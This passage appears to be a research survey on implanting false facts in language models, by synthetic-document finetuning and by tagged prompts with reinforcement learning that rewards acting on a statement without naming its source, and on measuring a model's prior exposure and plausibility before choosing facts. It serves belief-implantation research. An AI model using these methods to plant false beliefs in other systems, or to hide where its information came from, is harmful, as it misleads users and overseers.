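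*Narrow finetuning* in general, meaning training on a single topic, leaves traces of this kind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined five of the same false facts, including the cake temperature and the Kansas vote. Using fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text weakened the traces, but it also affected how far the models believed the facts. Slocum and colleagues also measured a model's average activations on ordinary web text unrelated to the fact, before and after SDF. The difference still pointed to words about the implanted topic, which shows what the training was about but not whether the model accepts the fact.

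The adversarial probe could distinguish the subtle facts from real knowledge, yet SDF models defended those facts under most kinds of pressure. If the probe had detected disbelief, one would expect it to show somewhere in the models' behavior, as it did for gravity. The probe and the behavior agree on the egregious facts but not on the subtle ones, so the probe alone can't establish whether the models believe the subtle facts.

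### The same categories with the facts in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts, so Sutradhar and Roger put the statement in a tagged part of the prompt instead. They kept the four categories but used new facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 10,280 false statements on 31 subjects, divided equally among the categories.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on synthetic documents about 1,025 of these statements. Each document followed a tag containing its statement, so the model learned to generate the document from the tag. They tested the model by putting a statement it hadn't been trained on into the tag and asking questions. In a second version, they added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the statement without naming the tag or the prompt as its source. For comparison, they trained 25 ordinary SDF models on one fact each.

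The method worked well on average. On simple questions, the belief rate for new statements rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with the statement in its prompt, but it almost always mentioned where the statement came from, which counted as a failure.

The categories came out in a different order from the one in the SDF experiment:

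| Test | Egregious, subtle and before-cutoff facts | Post-cutoff facts |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences and estimates | Nearly as good as SDF | Worse than SDF |
| Practical tasks | The model cited the prompt far more often than SDF models did | Worse than SDF |
| Questions that assume the true version | Worse than SDF | Worse than SDF |
| Repeated contradiction by the user | Worse than SDF, with egregious facts especially weak | Worse than SDF and especially weak |

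In the last of these tests, the user asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. On a separate set of 80 facts, the original model kept to the false statement through both challenges in 0.6% of conversations. The trained model did so in 47%, and in 55% after reinforcement learning. The training did more than teach the model to repeat the tag, but it did not make post-cutoff facts as secure as SDF did.

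The category averages also depend on who wrote the facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried 50 false statements from two public datasets, many of them blunt, such as the claim that the actor Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet. Without reinforcement learning, the belief rate was about 0.55 for these statements, compared with about 0.78 for their own facts. Training and testing on statements from the same generator had made the method look somewhat better than it was.

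The researchers looked for internal evidence with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after the original model had read the tag, the average count was 0.53 for false statements and 0.007 for true ones. In the trained model this difference almost disappeared, with averages of 0.013 and 0.010.

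The adversarial probe was a harder test because it could use any consistent difference, not just words for falsity. The training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Some of the change may therefore be a general loss of the signal rather than a new belief in the tagged statement.

### Why the order depends on the method

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes an earlier version of the categories, used for SDF, in which post-cutoff facts counted as the easiest because they don't have to contradict anything. That reasoning holds for SDF because SDF puts the new fact into the weights, so the prompt contains no source that the model could mention when it answers a question.

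The tag makes the statement's source visible, which fits Sutradhar and Roger's explanation that the model attributes information about unfamiliar events to the prompt. When the topic is familiar, the model can more easily mix the statement with information it already has. For example, when given a claim about the film stock used for *The Godfather*, the model wrote that it remembered this and added details about the director's choice.

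Sutradhar and Roger's stricter scoring also contributes to the difference. An answer that begins by citing the supplied information and then reasons from it correctly would fail in their experiment but could pass in Slocum and colleagues'.

But lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Many subtle facts are about effects or theorems that Claude made up, such as a "Steinmann thermal compression effect" beneath the Earth's crust. No model can have read about that effect, just as none can have read about an event in 2026. Yet for subtle facts, the tag worked nearly as well as SDF on consequences and estimates.

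The date of a made-up event may matter as well. In one example, Qwen3-8B calculated a company's age as if the year were 2023. A model that assumes this has good reason to treat news from 2026 as something it has only been told. An experimenter could check this by giving the same event an earlier date and seeing whether the model still cites the prompt. Even with the 2026 date, the trained model sometimes treated an event as something it remembered. When told that Tom Hanks had retired in February 2026 to make pottery, it wrote that it remembered the announcement.

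The two papers also used different kinds of post-cutoff fact. Most of those in the SDF experiment sounded likely, while Sutradhar and Roger's included a new fundamental force discovered at CERN and the disappearance of Jupiter's Great Red Spot, which are startling whether or not they contradict a stored answer. Scores therefore can't be safely compared between the two papers. But the difference in facts doesn't fully account for the effect of the method, because SDF did better than the tag on the same post-cutoff facts within the second paper.

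The pattern can also change with model size. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of statements, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It usually cited the prompt, and not only for post-cutoff facts.

### Matched real and made-up subjects

Unlike those two experiments, *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) compared real subjects with invented ones, as part of a larger study of why finetuning teaches some things easily and others badly. The researchers first finetuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's November 2023 cutoff. When they asked it about details such as the heat index recorded in a Philippine town on a certain day, it answered 11% of the questions correctly. By contrast, when they trained models to write in ten different tones, another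 model matched the answers to the right tone 96.3% of the time.

The gap may have arisen because tone concerns the model's own manner, while the articles concern the outside world. To test this and other explanations, the researchers took real people, companies, places, plants and animals from short Wikipedia articles and wrote a fictional counterpart for each. For instance, the Swiss referee Gottfried Dienst became Gotthard Dietrich, also a Swiss referee but with different dates and matches. They discarded any fictional subjects found to conflict with real facts.

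They then made up facts, such as the number of countries in which a referee had worked, about both the real and the fictional subjects. The two groups of facts were meant to differ only in whether the subject existed. They also varied the number of facts, their type, the format of the training text and the test. In total, they finetuned nearly 700 Gemini 1.5 models on 350 datasets and gave each model six kinds of test.

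Whether the subject was real or fictional made little difference, much less than other choices did. Models learned numbers less well than other details, and accuracy fell as the researchers taught more facts at once. Training on questions and answers worked much better than training on Wikipedia-style articles, even when the test was filling a gap in such an article.

These results also help to explain the 11%. The Wikipedia task combined article-style training, many numbers and a large quantity of facts, so its result isn't evidence that post-cutoff facts are inherently hard to learn. The task differed from the SDF experiment in the same ways. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents for each fact, while Zhao and colleagues had one article for each event. The Wikipedia task was also scored more strictly. A question about a heat index has one right answer, whereas a belief test usually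 checks which of two accounts the model's answer fits. In the larger study, wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude. A model that answers 912 when the figure is 578 fails an exact question but could pass a test that contrasts hundreds with thousands.

### How the three results fit together

Zhao and colleagues designed their facts to avoid conflict with anything the model knew. They chose real subjects with short articles because it is hard to make up facts about famous ones without contradicting common knowledge. In both conditions, the model had no stored answer that conflicted with the new fact and had probably read little about the subject. The two fact regimes they compared were invented facts and made-up additions to obscure real subjects. Their result supports using fictional names in place of obscure real ones to test whether finetuning can teach a new, harmless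 detail.

Slocum and colleagues used facts that were nearly all about subjects the model had already learned about. Their categories differed in how strongly the claim contradicted what the model had learned, which Zhao and colleagues had kept constant. Results differed greatly between these categories but hardly at all between those in the Gemini study. Both findings fit the idea that finetuning works least well when a claim contradicts what the model has learned, and that an unfamiliar name alone makes little difference.

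The Gemini result doesn't extend to every use of invented names. It is an average over six kinds of test, which could hide a difference in one of them, and it didn't include famous subjects. Models have little knowledge to reason with when the subject is an obscure referee, real or fictional. In the two-hop experiments, models did far better when the facts were linked by something familiar, like Scala. Zhao and colleagues found that models were poor at using finetuned facts in multi-step reasoning generally.

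None of the three experiments tested all four combinations of known or invented subject and conflict or no conflict. The earlier African Union Commission example shows that this is possible. Ilva Torrund, who is invented, and Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, who is real, could each appear in two false statements, one saying that she chaired the African Union Commission in 2020 and the other that she chaired the invented Quellmar Tidal Commission that year. If conflict is what matters, a finetuned model should accept both Quellmar statements more readily than either African Union statement, since the African Union statements conflict with the fact that Moussa Faki Mahamat held that post.

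## Measuring what the model has read and what it finds plausible

For the comparison between Torrund and Dlamini-Zuma to work, the model should correctly identify Faki as chair of the African Union Commission in 2020, its pretraining data should not mention Torrund, and it should not assign a much higher probability to one Quellmar statement than to the other before editing. Sorting facts into regimes doesn't guarantee these conditions, since the unedited model already favored some post-cutoff falsehoods. Experimenters can measure pretraining exposure and prior plausibility for each candidate fact before they choose any.

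### Scoring candidates on the untouched model

The plausibility scores and test answers should come from the exact version of the model that the experiment will later train, edit or prompt. A workable order is:

1. Write several times as many candidates as the experiment needs. Give each one a question, a false answer and, where one exists, a true answer.
2. Count how often the names, and pairs of names, appear in the training text. If the text is secret, use a substitute.
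3. Ask the question without supplying any information, in several wordings and with each common name for the subject.
4. Record how probable the model makes each answer, with the options in both orders.
5. Set a limit for each score and choose facts that meet it. Then score the chosen facts again with fresh questions.

The second scoring is needed because all these measures are noisy. Some facts get a low plausibility score by chance, and choosing the lowest scorers favors those facts, so the chosen facts' scores will tend to rise when measured again. Experimenters should also set the limits before training, because if they drop facts afterwards, they can produce a high success rate just by removing the failures.

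The measures of exposure fail in different ways:

| Measure | What it misses | What it wrongly counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence count | Paraphrases, translations, changed punctuation | Very little |
| Name count | Pronouns, nicknames, other spellings | Namesakes and ordinary words |
| Count of two names together | Passages that leave one of them implicit | Passages that mention both but don't state the fact |
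| Wikipedia page views | Text about subjects that few people look up | Interest that arose after the training cutoff |
| Questions without help | Facts the model learned but can't retrieve from that wording | Lucky guesses |

### Exact counts

The training data for some models, including OLMo and Pythia, is public. Pythia's comes from The Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens. Infini-gram is a search index that covers several such collections and counts the exact matches for a given string of tokens.

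Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used it to count how often sentences from six novels appear in the training data of both model families. These counts are minimums, because a copy with a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place doesn't match, and the OLMo-2 models finish pretraining on extra text that the index leaves out. A zero can also mean that the server was down or the query was malformed, so Nik Khah started every batch with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* and discarded the batch if they returned zero. He used sentences of 10 to 16 words because a 140-word paragraph typically returned zero even though whole copies of the book were in the data.

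Counting exact matches works better for quotations than for facts. A search for the sentence "Moussa Faki Mahamat chaired the African Union Commission in 2020" might return no matches even if the model has read the same information in hundreds of other wordings. An English query also misses French news reports, which call the body the Commission de l'Union africaine. For most candidate facts, counting how often the names appear is more useful.

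### Counting names and pairs of names

A text search for a name can miss mentions of the subject and find mentions of other things. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the American football team "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds a city and an animal. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They labelled every mention of about seven million people, places and things in English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's links and software that works out what each name or pronoun refers to. They then compared searches by label with ordinary text searches for 1,000 subjects.

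The labelled search found more correct passages than text search for 66 to 80% of subjects, depending on the type of text search. Over 97% of the passages it returned were about the right subject. With a text search for exact names, that figure fell to 84% as the search returned more passages. Adding nicknames and ignoring capital letters lowered it to 27%, because a nickname such as "the Queen City" can refer to several places.

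Researchers who do want to include other names should therefore filter them first. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used GPT-4.1 to keep only the names that refer to a single subject. This removes names like "us" for the United States, which would match a pronoun in millions of documents.

Labelling software also misses some mentions, especially of obscure subjects. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used it to count names in The Pile. They dropped any name with a count of zero because the software may have failed to recognise it, which left 4,284 of their 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name. Someone looking for obscure true facts would lose too many this way, and may have to check the zeros by hand.

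Even a perfect count of a subject's name measures how often the model has read about the subject, not how often it has read the fact. The usual remedy is to count passages that contain both the subject and the answer. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) assumes that a sentence expresses a fact if it contains both names, and matches other versions of each, such as "Boeing" for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". The assumption is crude, but these pair counts predict recall well. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on their labelled text. The models answered 7.4% of all questions in a standard test of mostly obscure facts, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Pair counts tracked accuracy better than page views or counts of either name alone.

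*Counting Clues* (2025) reports that infini-gram counts two terms as occurring together only within a window of at most 1,000 tokens, and that it estimates the count if either term occurs more than 500,000 times. A query can join no more than four alternative names, so longer lists need several queries, and the researcher has to correct for passages that match more than one query.

For a counterfactual fact, the experimenter needs two pair counts, one for the subject with the true answer and one for the subject with the false answer. Gottesman and colleagues found that both counts mattered when they tested whether a prompt could override what their billion-parameter model had learned. For example, they wrote that the capital of France is Rome, then had the model complete "The capital of France is". The model adopted the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely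 appeared together in training. It also adopted a false answer more often when that answer had rarely appeared with the subject.

Neither count shows what the passages state. Dlamini-Zuma and the African Union Commission must appear together in thousands of documents, because she led it until 2017, but possibly none of them states that she led it in 2020. When a false answer has a high pair count, the experimenter should read a sample of the passages.

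### Checking that invented names are new

Counts are also the best test of whether an invented name is really new. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, needed subjects that were absent from the Pythia models' training data. They took real people, companies and products from Wikipedia and used another model, Gemma, to write a similar made-up name for each, such as an Australian-sounding name for an Australian cyclist. For each of eight relations, such as where a person was born, they looked up 1,000 names in The Pile, half real and half made up.

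The median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names, depending on the relation, and between 0 and 2 for made-up names. The method works on average, but a median of 2 means that about half the made-up names in that group occurred at least twice. The relation between people and places had the most matches, which is unsurprising, since a believable first name and surname often belong to somebody. The researchers checked only a sample and acknowledge that the remaining matches may have affected their results. A smaller experiment can check every name, since a thousand queries take about half a minute at Nik Khah's speed of about thirty milliseconds each.

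They also searched The Pile's much smaller validation set, text that developers set aside for testing. The median count for real names there was between 0 and 2. An experimenter who had searched only that set could have mistaken well-documented companies for unknown ones, so a count of zero is weak evidence that a name is unknown unless the collection is about as large as the model's training data.

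### When the training data are secret

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers often search an open collection instead. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the Dolma collection and states that it is a proxy for the text its models had read. Its exposure score for a concept is the average of log₁₀(count + 1) over the important words in the concept's name and each adjacent pair of them. The logarithm keeps very common words from dominating, and adding 1 allows for counts of zero. The paper warns that a concept can score high because its name contains common English words, even if the model has read little about the concept. For example, the invented people called Russ, Hay and Showing in the two-hop experiments would all score high.

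Counts from a substitute collection can show that a text is famous, but they're a poor guide to whether the model read one obscure document or ten. Across 747 sentences from novels, Nik Khah found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the counts in the OLMo-2 and Pythia data, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the OLMo-2 data and ten times in the Pythia data. The two collections agreed much better about famous lines with more than a thousand copies.

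#### Page views

The number of visits to a Wikipedia page is easy to obtain and has long served as a measure of popularity. Mozafari and colleagues compared it with how often each subject appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. The average rank correlation was 0.76 across 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, but only 0.10 among the rarest subjects.

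The higher figure probably overstates how well page views work as a measure. For each type, the researchers drew 5,000 subjects and kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, and even a rough measure can tell two such extreme groups apart. Within each group the counts vary less, which lowers the correlation. But someone choosing obscure facts has to work within the lower group, where page views provide almost no information. Page views also keep changing after the model's training data end. For this reason, the researchers stopped counting visits at the end of 2024, and they give Greenland as an example of a subject that may have become far more popular since.

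Asking the model itself worked somewhat better. When the researchers showed the larger OLMo model two subjects at a time and asked which was more popular, the resulting ranking correlated with the counts at 0.80 overall and 0.31 among the rarest subjects. When they asked it to score each subject's popularity from 0 to 1,000, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.24. None of these methods ranks obscure subjects reliably.

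#### Signs of exposure inside the model

At ordinary levels of repetition, a low loss on a sentence is only weak evidence that a model has read it, even though reading a text should make it easier to predict. Nik Khah compared real sentences with versions that, in most cases, differed by one word and were absent from the training data. He measured how often a small OLMo-2 model had a lower loss on a sentence it had read than on one it hadn't, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.60 for sentences from the middle of novels, and it did not improve as the number of copies rose from one to nearly a thousand. It was 0.83 for famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, though he had only twelve of those.

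Classifiers trained on activations look more promising. Srinivas and colleagues trained one to tell real names from made-up ones, and it scored above 0.9 on the same scale for Pythia models with more than two billion parameters. However, people chose the real names and Gemma wrote the made-up ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize Gemma's style rather than whether the model had seen a name.

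*Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (Suslov, November 2026) reports a stricter test. Suslov finetuned Qwen3-0.6B on 155,844 questions and answers about invented people and left other invented people out. After finetuning, the model correctly answered all 384 training questions in a sample. Suslov then trained a classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of a question, whether the question was about people from the training data, people left out, or some of each.

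It was right 67 to 69% of the time, but only about half the time on the mixed questions. Access to the model's weights didn't improve its accuracy overall. Qwen3-0.6B is a very small model, and a larger one might retain clearer traces of its training data. But Suslov knew exactly what the finetuning data contained, and the model had learned them well. An experimenter can't expect both with a closed model's pretraining data. For now, this kind of prediction can't replace a count for choosing individual facts.

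#### Closed-book questions

The remaining option is to ask the model the question without giving it documents or search results. This measures what the model can recall, which is often what matters for an experiment. It is weaker evidence of what the model has read, since a model may fail to learn something it read, or may recognise a name but recall nothing about it.

The answer can also depend on which name the question uses. Nishida and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and asked about the same subject under different names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In an initial test, the model got one question right and the other wrong in 23.7% of pairs. In the full study of 13 models, changes in spelling or accents did little harm, but initials such as NYT for *The New York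 Times* caused many failures.

Sometimes the less standard name worked better. Pythia-12B gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly gave soccer when he was called Pepillo II. It may have retrieved the fact through the second name, or guessed the world's most popular sport.

The evidence an experimenter needs should depend on how they will use the fact. They need correct answers across several wordings before treating it as known, and failures under every common name for its subject before treating it as unknown. Even after those failures, the model may have read the fact without learning to retrieve it.

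### Ratings and answer probabilities

Researchers commonly measure how plausible the model finds a statement either by asking it for a rating or by offering it a true and a false answer and reading off the probability it gives each. The second method doesn't require the model to describe its own opinion.

Slocum and colleagues compared the two methods on their 24 false facts. For the rating, they asked the unmodified model to score each statement from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), with 5 meaning false but conceivable. For the probabilities, they wrote 40 two-option questions per fact. In one, they asked for the equation for gravitational attraction, gave the inverse square law as option A and the inverse cube law as option B, and told the model to reply with just the letter. They averaged the log-probabilities of the false option and tested how well each measure predicted the model's belief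 after SDF.

The answer probabilities predicted it well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts (r² near 0.6) for most measures of belief. The ratings were a weaker predictor. This resembles Mozafari and colleagues' finding that OLMo judged popularity better by comparing two subjects than by scoring one. Some of the two-option format's advantage may come from showing the model the rival answer, which a rating of a single statement doesn't do.

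The figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 facts. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation, the 95% interval for r² is about 0.3 to 0.8. The figure also describes how strongly the model believed each fact at the end of training, which includes belief it already had before training. The regression is good evidence that experimenters should measure prior plausibility, but it doesn't show that 60% of the success of SDF depends on prior plausibility.

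Some companies don't reveal their models' answer probabilities. An experimenter can instead ask the question many times and count the answers, but this is imprecise for unlikely answers. If the model gives an answer with a probability of 1 in 10, a hundred samples estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.03. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the answer usually won't appear in a hundred samples, so the experimenter can't distinguish it from an answer with a probability of 1 in a million.

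### Working out one score

Suppose an experimenter asks who chaired the African Union Commission in 2020 and offers Faki as option A and Dlamini-Zuma as option B. The model gives the letter A a log-probability of −0.1 and the letter B a log-probability of −2.3. These are natural logarithms, so the probabilities are

- true option: *e*^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905
- false option: *e*^(−2.3) ≈ 0.100

They add up to slightly more than 1 only because the logarithms are rounded. Dividing by the total gives the normalised probability of the false option:

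0.100 / (0.100 + 0.905) ≈ 0.10

The untouched model therefore gives the false answer about one chance in ten when it has to choose between the two.

Normalising can hide that both letters are improbable. Log-probabilities of −4.0 and −6.2 would also give 0.10, because the gap between them is the same, but the two letters would then share only about 2% of the total probability. The model would almost always have written something else, perhaps a refusal or a full sentence. It's worth recording the two letters' combined probability too, and rewriting any question where it is low.

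#### Option order

The score of 0.10 could partly reflect a preference for the letter A. Suppose the experimenter swaps the letters, and the false option, now A, gets −1.2 while the true option, now B, gets −0.36.

| Order | False option | True option | Normalised probability of the false option |
|---|---|---|---|
| True option first | −2.3 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| False option first | −1.2 | −0.36 | 0.30 |

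The gap in favor of the true answer is 2.2 in the first order and 0.84 in the second. Averaging the two cancels out any constant preference for either letter. The average is 1.52, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^1.52), or about 0.18, for the false answer. An experimenter who had set an upper limit of 0.15 and used only the first order would have accepted this fact by mistake.

#### Wording

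Some researchers compare the probabilities of whole sentences instead of letters, but these scores are very sensitive to word choice. When Nik Khah replaced one word in a sentence from a novel with a near-synonym, such as "house" with "cottage", the models gave the original a higher probability in over 90% of cases, by about 0.4 per token on the same logarithmic scale. Over a sentence of 15 tokens, that adds up to 6, which makes the original about 400 times as probable. By comparison, the gap between Faki and Dlamini-Zuma in the first order was 2.2.

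The preference was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times, so it came from the author's word choice, not memory. A false statement also usually differs from its true version by a word or two. If the false version sounds less natural, a sentence score will make it look less plausible for reasons unrelated to the facts.

Multiple-choice questions answered by letter avoid most of this, but their wording still matters. Nishida and colleagues asked each question in two wordings and found that accuracy could vary between them, although the differences between types of name stayed much the same. Averaging over several questions, as Slocum and colleagues did with their 40, reduces the influence of any one wording.

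#### Name familiarity

A model may also prefer an answer because it has read that name more often. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) uses questions about which of two things has more of some property to test the hypothesis that a model can lean towards the more frequent name whatever the true values are. Frequency varies widely even among familiar subjects. In the training data of OLMo-2-13B, a few countries, such as the United States and France, appear very often, while most of the 215 countries and territories appear far less often.

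In the African Union example, this could matter most for the obscure true fact. If the model prefers Dlamini-Zuma to Amara Essy as the chair in 2002, it may find that answer more plausible, or it may just know her name better. The experimenter can offer the same two names in a question about the invented Quellmar Tidal Commission. The model can't know the answer, so any preference must come from the names or the wording. Subtracting this preference from the one in the real question gives a better estimate of what the model believes about the African Union. The correction is only approximate, because a model may reasonably think one person is more likely to head any commission.

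### Whether a low prior protects a belief

In the SDF experiment that compared related beliefs with control beliefs in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the statements that a model found least plausible moved most under training. The experiment implanted three egregious falsehoods in each model. For each falsehood, it tracked 20 statements that the falsehood would make more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated controls. For example, a model trained on documents about a new dwarf planet might find it more likely that schools had updated their science curricula. A probe measured how true the model represented each statement to be, on a scale from 0 to 1.

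Related statements that started low rose more than those that started higher, with an average rank correlation of −0.67 between starting value and change. Negations that started high fell the most, with a correlation of −0.39, so extreme starting values did not make these neighbouring beliefs more resistant to change.

The measurement itself produces part of this pattern. A statement that starts at 0.94 can rise by only 0.06, and if the probe is noisy, unusually low readings will tend to be followed by higher ones. The control statements showed no such trend, which suggests that noise isn't the full explanation. Training on falsehoods also narrowed the gap between the scores of true and false statements in general. In the larger model, ordinary truths averaged 0.90 before training and 0.70 after training on documents claiming that arithmetic varies from place to place. A general drift towards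 the middle would make extreme beliefs look especially easy to change.

The implanted falsehoods themselves moved as follows:

| Implanted falsehood | Documents | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 450°F | 40,000 | 0.27 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.47 |
| New dwarf planet found in 2024 | 60,000 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Arithmetic varies by location | 80,000 | 0.68 to 0.89 | 0.40 to 0.94 |

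Some of the starting values are hard to accept as measures of plausibility. The probe gave 0.68 to the claim that arithmetic varies by location, but even a small model is unlikely to find that claim more probable than not. The number of documents also differed between the three facts, so the table can't isolate the effect of the starting value.

Even taken at face value, these results are compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues, who predicted the final level of belief, not the change. In the larger model, the claim about cakes rose by 0.38 and the claim about the dwarf planet by only 0.09, but the claim about cakes ended far lower. Belief in a claim with a low prior can therefore rise a lot and still end up weak. Implausible facts will look easy to implant if an experimenter reports only the change, and hard if the experimenter reports only the final level. Publishing each fact's starting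 and final scores together lets readers check both.

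## Using invented facts

An experimenter who invents a fact already knows much about what the model believes before training on it. A model that has never read about Ilva Torrund can't have memorised which commission she chaired, so it has no stored answer to interfere with the new one. Because the experimenter writes all the text about her, they also know how often the model read the fact, in what words and in what order. Researchers can usually only estimate these things for facts from pretraining.

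### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) tested for this failure using facts about real and invented people.

For the real people, they asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, giving them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name the child of each parent. It couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, Tom Cruise, for example, and it named the right child for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each.

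Word order may not explain the failure. Pfeiffer's name appears in far less text than that of her son, Cruise, so a model could fail on a question that starts from the rarer name even if it stored every fact in both directions. The test pairs also included only parents GPT-4 had already named, so its score when asked for the parent is 100% by design.

Another possible explanation was that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues checked this with Llama-1 models that had no such training, and these models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. But the researchers didn't know exactly what text any of the models had been trained on, so they called their conclusions from the celebrity experiment tentative.

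Their other test used people who don't exist. GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so that Daphne Barrington became the director of *A Journey Through Time* and Uriah Hawthorne the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. For 30 of these people the training text always gave the name before the description, and for another 30 it always gave the description first. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases. A further 30 people appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be turned round. After finetuning, the largest GPT-3 model scored as follows:

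| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

Frequency can't explain these results, because each name appeared as often as its description and the model failed in both directions. With the celebrities, the harder direction always ran from the obscure person to the famous one. For the invented people, the model hadn't learned even a weak reverse link. When a name had come before its description in training, Berglund and colleagues found that prompting with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one, with no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes.

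If the experiment had used only invented people, the failure could have been due to a short finetuning run storing facts in an unusual way. The results on celebrities make that less likely, because GPT-4 learned about them in ordinary training. A paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, published within days, also found that models trained from scratch on synthetic data failed completely on reversed questions.

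Later work traced the failure to how developers train these models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling gaps using the text on both sides. On a reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A new finetuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once in its normal order and once with the words reversed but the names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks.

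Golovneva and colleagues also explain why models still fail to reverse some facts after training on trillions of tokens. By Zipf's law, a few items account for most mentions and the rest are rare, so many facts are mentioned too rarely to appear in both orders. Frequency may therefore determine which natural facts a model fails to reverse, even though the experiments with invented people showed that order matters when frequency is equal. It is safest to write every invented fact in both orders, unless order is what the experiment tests.

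### Invented authors in unlearning research

Unlearning means training a model to forget something, such as a person's private data. Researchers want the result to match a model that never read the data, but they rarely have such a model for comparison when the data is about real people. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) solved this by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each.

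*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers finetune a model on all 4,000 questions and then make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors. They compare it with a model finetuned only on the remaining authors. They also ask it about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts to see whether unlearning damaged its other knowledge.

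None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried was effective. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes the dataset as the de facto testbed for unlearning. But its smallest test removes only two authors, or 40 questions. A method that succeeds on the dataset might also still fail to remove facts learned in pretraining, which may have appeared in hundreds of documents and become connected with much else the model learned.

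### Making the names

An invented name like Ilva Torrund has to be believable but not belong to a real person. Dies and colleagues generated names, such as Norminsk for a city, with a program that builds them from letter pairs common in a list of existing names. They then checked that none matched anything real by searching databases and the web and running the names through a tagging model.

Language models write more natural names but tend to repeat themselves. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make up 100 events, and gave it a year and some random words for each to force variety. Even so, Lila Harrington, Lila Sorvino and Lillian Abbott all appear as options for one question about ice cream carts.

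If the training data are public, searching them for an invented fact is a better way to check that it's new to the model than searching the web, which includes text the model never saw. Either result can go out of date. The invented people Daphne Barrington and Uriah Hawthorne have been mentioned online since 2023, so newer models have probably been trained on text about them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues released the code that generates their data, so other teams can produce a fresh set.

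A name can be new and still tell the model something. Sutradhar and Roger matched 24 invented things with real ones of the same type to test whether models could tell them apart. Some of the invented names would suit other experiments better than others:

| Invented name | Real match | What a model could work out from the name |
|---|---|---|
| Ondari River | Irrawaddy River | Very little, except perhaps a region |
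| orrenite | olivine | The ending "-ite" suggests a mineral |
| *Lophura brennae* (a bird) | *Lophura nycthemera* | *Lophura* is a real genus of pheasants |
| element vantalium | element rhenium | It is missing from the periodic table |

The invented name "orrenite" suits a question about where people mine it but not one about what it is, because the ending "-ite" suggests a mineral. "Vantalium" is a more serious problem because it sounds like an element. The model has stored the full list of named elements, so a claim that chemists use vantalium in batteries contradicts that list and belongs to the counterfactual regime. The same is true of an invented ocean or planet in the solar system. Invented towns, companies, minor officials and novels are safer because no person or model has a complete list of them.

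### Choosing the relation and the answer

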